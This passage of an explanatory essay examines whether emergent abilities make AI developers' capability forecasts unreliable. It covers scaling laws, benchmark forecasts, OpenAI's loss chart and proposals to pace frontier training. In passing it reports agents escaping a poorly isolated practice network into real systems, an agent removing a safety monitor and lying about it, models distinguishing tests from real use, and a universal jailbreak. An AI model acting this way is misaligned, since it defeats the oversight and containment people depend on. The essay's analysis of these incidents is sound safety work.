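Anthropic says neither it nor its testing partner knew about the error until additional monitoring revealed it. It thinks that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It says the models looked for any way to reach the flag, as such exercises train human experts to do. The company also thinks Claude might have behaved differently if its prompt had stated that internet access was available.

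The models needed considerable skill to get into real systems, and greater scale may have helped provide it. But they would have stayed on the practice network if it had been properly isolated. Anthropic had tested their abilities against a practice target, and learned only afterwards how they would behave when they could reach a real one.

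## Whether emergence makes developers' predictions unreliable

Anthropic learned how its agents would behave near real systems only after they had reached some. Surprises like this support a general argument against trusting developers' forecasts:

1. Nobody can extrapolate some abilities of large models from smaller ones.
2. The abilities that matter most, because they are dangerous or valuable, are among them.
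3. Developers rely on extrapolation when they decide what to train and release.

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues made an early version of the argument that developers' predictions are unreliable where they matter most. They added that scaling laws encourage firms to build large models quickly by making the work more like engineering than trial and error.

If the important abilities can't be extrapolated, developers' predictions are unreliable, and they become dangerous when developers act on them. The strength of this argument also depends on what a developer is trying to predict.

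### Six things a developer might predict

| Target | Example of a forecast | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The next model will reach a loss of 0.70 | Good when the small and large models share a training recipe |
| Average over many benchmarks | A general index will rise by 15 points in a year | Good since 2024 |
| One task | The model will solve 60% of a set of coding problems | Varies greatly; worst when small models score at chance |
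| Date | Some company's model will score 90% by next March | Often wrong by months |
| Dangerous threshold | The model will be able to attack a well-defended company unaided | Few published forecasts |
| Conduct in use | An agent will stay inside the network it is allowed to use | No formula exists |

Averages are easier to predict than single tasks because errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 40 tasks are each wrong by about 10 points, and the errors are unrelated, the forecast for the average is wrong by only about 1.6 points (10 divided by the square root of 40). For example, David Owen found that he could predict overall performance on BIG-Bench from compute, but not performance on individual tasks (cited in Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*).

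The date when models will reach a given ability depends on how much companies spend and how fast their methods improve, as well as on how models respond to scale. To predict when models will become dangerous, forecasters must also decide which test score corresponds to real danger. Predicting a model's abilities is not enough to predict its conduct, because a more capable model may behave better or worse than its predecessor.

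### Whether some abilities resist extrapolation

The case against this claim is that many abilities said to be unpredictable can be predicted with better measurement. Some jumps in scores disappear when nearly correct answers get partial credit, and downstream scaling laws have predicted several benchmark scores well. Post-training doesn't always disrupt this predictability either, as the ceilings that Zhang and colleagues fitted to post-trained models stayed stable on four of six benchmarks.

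Taking compute into account made those ceilings only modestly better as forecasts. On newer models, the share below the curve missed its 98% target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a flat ceiling that ignored compute. The researchers also warn that a new kind of training could raise the ceiling at the same compute. Forecasters would discover this only when newer models began to exceed the curve.

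The best recent evidence that some abilities are hard to predict by extrapolation comes from OpenAI. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how the loss of the company's base models had fallen since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls this measure log-perplexity, another name for loss. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with each level of loss. The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

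| Loss | Typical probability | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | New answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | More such abilities, which OpenAI can't yet name |

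OpenAI measured these losses on its own computer code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so they can't be compared with the losses on general text discussed earlier. Pachocki forecasts the loss but predicts almost nothing about what the model will do. He admits it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

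The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on the chart. That may well be true, but it doesn't prove that nobody could have predicted this. Outsiders didn't have the losses, and OpenAI has not published a set of attempted predictions that failed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a model predicts a passage of 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.9 per token, for a total of 900. If a new method divides the same passage into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.0 per token. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve may also be an artefact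 of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

Models with similar losses can have very different abilities, which is a bigger problem for forecasting from loss. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score about the same. When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, no model could complete the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises. In April 2026 the institute judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Most of that difference must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining, including training the model to reason at length.

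Some abilities are therefore hard to extrapolate with current methods, but often for reasons other than a sudden jump at some scale. Even a perfect scaling law for pretraining would not have predicted most of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5.

### Whether dangerous and valuable abilities are among them

Dangerous abilities mostly draw on ordinary ones. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill, for example, was a side effect of general improvements that Anthropic wanted. Testers were already tracking such skills, and Pimpale and colleagues included a hacking test in their February 2025 forecasts. Nobody who followed the field should have been surprised that models were getting better at hacking.

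Two companies' models also reached a similar level within weeks of each other. GPT-5.5 completed the same 32-step simulated attack as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced earlier that month. If such abilities arose purely by chance, two different models would be unlikely to gain them so close together. A shared factor, such as general programming skill, probably explains both results.

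That is a good reason to expect the ability eventually, but a developer can't use it to predict which model will have it. If the threshold is shared, two similar companies would also cross it at about the same time, even if neither predicted it.

Mathematics is OpenAI's main example of a valuable ability that arrived suddenly. The company had given its models open problems for more than a year. Pachocki says that after it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks a similar change is plausible in AI research.

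OpenAI was already testing for this ability, so a lack of testing doesn't explain the surprise. But an open problem is an all-or-nothing test. A proof with one wrong step fails, so earlier models may have been getting closer without any visible success. OpenAI might have had some warning if it had graded the partial proofs. Mowshowitz believes Pachocki's account but questions whether the lower loss caused the improvement, because nearly everything about the models improves over time.

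Both examples suggest that developers can often foresee the kind of ability but not when it will become reliable enough to matter. The timing is important for safety because a company needs its defences ready before the model exists. The argument is stronger for abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues add that experiments on smaller models may not accurately show the harms of larger ones. But nobody seems to have counted how many dangerous abilities came as a surprise and how many grew as expected, and people remember the surprises better.

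### Whether developers act on extrapolation

Developers can reply that they test the finished model before releasing it, rather than relying on a forecast. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, they often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. With such testing, a wrong forecast would waste money without putting the public at risk.

This describes release decisions fairly, but training decisions come earlier. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) shows how heavily Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, relies on scaling laws in its plans. He expects "Powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, if the laws hold for another year or two. He also admits that in earlier years nobody knew exactly what shape AI's effects would take, which made it hard to design the right policies.

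Testing before release also protects people only if the model can't do harm before it is released, which is now less safe to assume. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and companies now use new models internally to help develop their successors. A developer needs some idea of a model's abilities before training and testing it, so that it can properly isolate the computers the model runs on.

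Because developers test their models, they depend less on scaling laws for release decisions than the argument assumes. But they still have to predict how a model will behave in use from how it behaved in the test.

### Forecasts of general progress

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its article *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Epoch later estimated the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024.

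GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At a gain of 15 points a year, the best score would have been about 166 in early September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 167. Few forecasts of performance on single tasks have been as accurate over a year.

The same method would have failed two years earlier. Epoch found that the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. At that rate, the best score would have risen by about 19 points between April 2024 and September 2026, compared with 36 at the faster rate. Extending a straight line gives good forecasts until the rate of progress changes, and the past trend doesn't show when that will happen. The index is also an average, so OpenAI could not have used a forecast of 166 to predict whether Astra could break into computer networks.

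Outside experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions about AI, the median expert forecast for 2026 on a hard coding test was 14%, but models reached 33%. The forecast and the result used different sets of problems, which may explain some of the gap. The institute still concludes from recent results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These experts did not have the small training runs from which developers extrapolate, so their errors are better evidence about outside forecasting than about scaling laws.

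### Forecasts for agents, made in 2025 and now due

Pimpale and colleagues made more detailed predictions in February 2025 about how well the best AI agents would do at the start of 2026. Companies no longer published the compute used for their best models, so the researchers started from release dates and used two formulas:

Elo = c × (release date) + d

score = S(e × Elo + f)

S is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to existing models. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Under the standard Elo formula, people should prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time.

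The researchers first tried several methods on 38 existing models, using older ones to predict newer ones. For the best models of each period, the Elo method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points. Predicting scores directly from the date gave 12.5 points, and using training compute instead of the date in the Elo method gave 19.7. The most accurate method, with an error of 8.2 points, used a general capability number like that of Ruan and colleagues. The researchers chose Elo because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating.

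They then made separate forecasts for a plain agent with three simple tools and for the best publicly known agents, which developers had tuned to the tests:

| Test | Plain agent, January 2026 | Tuned agent, January 2026 | Date for a high score, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
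| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 is the expert level) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates in the first two rows are for tuned agents. The RE-Bench range covers nearly eight years, so almost any outcome would fit it.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language-model progress, lists Claude Opus 4.5 as a November 2025 milestone on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported that it scored 80.9%, about 6 points below the forecast for tuned agents. On Cybench, Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.5%, more than 10 points above the forecast, although the model had ten attempts at each exercise.

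Those errors are about as large as the tests on older models had suggested. The method did reasonably well over almost a year, even though it didn't account for the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer. Pimpale and colleagues had expected that omission to make their forecasts too low, which may have happened on Cybench but not on SWE-bench Verified. They had also assumed that a perfect score was possible on both benchmarks, but any faulty problems would lower the highest achievable score.

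The agent, which is the program around the model, mattered more than either error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with the researchers' plain agent and 62.2% with the best public agent that used it. A forecaster who predicted the model's ability perfectly but guessed wrong about the agent could have missed by 29 points.

These forecasts extend an industry-wide trend, so they show roughly when some model will reach a given score, but a developer can't use them to predict what a particular training run will produce. The researchers also caution that there are few leading models to learn from, and that some of their tests looked only two months ahead.

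### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Developers also expect too much. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In June 2026 he wrote that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, a weaker claim about a much smaller group of programmers. He was right that AI would write more of the code, but he expected it to happen too soon.

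OpenAI's chief scientist was also disappointed, telling reporters at the release of GPT-5.5 that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He then predicted "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". By November the company was reporting that its loss had fallen much faster in 2026, which it attributed mainly to long-term research and investment in compute.

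That prediction was broadly right, though too vague to score, and Pachocki probably knew about models that OpenAI had not yet released. As in his later forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70, he predicted something important without specifying what. Disappointments of this kind are hard to blame on emergence, because an ability that appears suddenly makes forecasts too low rather than too high.

### Testing and precaution in place of prediction

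Developers who can't predict a dangerous ability can still look for it during and after training. Kendiukhov would like them to also watch the model's internal circuits during training for early signs of unsafe behaviour. He compares studying only finished models to an autopsy, which reveals the cause of death too late to prevent it. Finding circuits still takes a great deal of manual work, so ordinary tests during training are a more practical safeguard for now.

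When tests can't settle whether a model has a dangerous ability, a company can act as if it does. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called Critical for the most dangerous cyber abilities. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, making it the first OpenAI model at that level in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) is OpenAI's account of these events.

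The reasoning behind such a rule is that one mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose that treating a safe model as dangerous causes 1 unit of harm through delay, while treating a dangerous model as safe causes 20 units. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 1 − p from treating it as dangerous and 20p from treating it as safe. Treating it as dangerous has the lower expected harm whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A company therefore doesn't need to know that a model is dangerous before it acts, or to have predicted the danger before training.

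OpenAI's later classification of Astra suggests that the precaution was justified. But the rule works only for dangers on the company's list, so it would not have helped with an ability nobody had considered. It also becomes less informative as models improve. If every new model succeeds at the tests that a harmless model would fail, the company can never rule out a danger, and the classification no longer distinguishes one model from another.

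A classification also has to lead to safeguards that work. In April 2026 the UK institute spent six hours looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a "universal jailbreak", a way around the restrictions on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer, however, the institute could not properly verify the final version.

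A cyber classification also does not predict how a model will behave. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another lapse in October, when an Astra agent removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. The agent needed some skill to do this, but measuring that skill would not have shown how the agent would use it.

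The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is similarly cautious about testing. It concludes that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It also warns that models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go undetected. Pachocki expects this problem to get worse.

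### Limits proposed since October 2026

In his November post, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for instance by finding a successor to the method they use now, reading a model's written reasoning. A company can forecast a model's loss before training and measure it during training, so it would know when it was approaching a limit without needing to know which abilities lay beyond it.

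GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 illustrate a weakness of the proposal, which is that post-training can add dangerous abilities without changing the loss. A limit on loss would therefore need other limits or tests that apply after post-training. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their loss, that loss does not correspond directly to particular tasks, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss.

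Companies also measure loss on different text and with different tokens. Microsoft has made one direct comparison with OpenAI, because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model has a loss of 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described as close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. He suggested that other companies report loss per byte of text instead, which would remove the effect of different tokens but not of different test data.

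In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he wants developers to assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally. He also wants independent testers, a government authority that can block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers can use a powerful new model to help develop its successor.

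La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next leading model from November to January. It also reports that the company is trying out a 14-day wait between training each new model and using it for research on the next one's abilities. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay.

A waiting period gives testers time to find a new ability before developers use the model to help build a more capable one, so nobody has to predict the ability in advance. An assessment before training would have to rely on predictions from the same trends and small models that have given developers little warning of particular abilities. It could still be useful if the assessors planned for a range of outcomes instead of a single forecast. For example, they could require enough isolation to contain a model considerably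 more capable than the developer expects.
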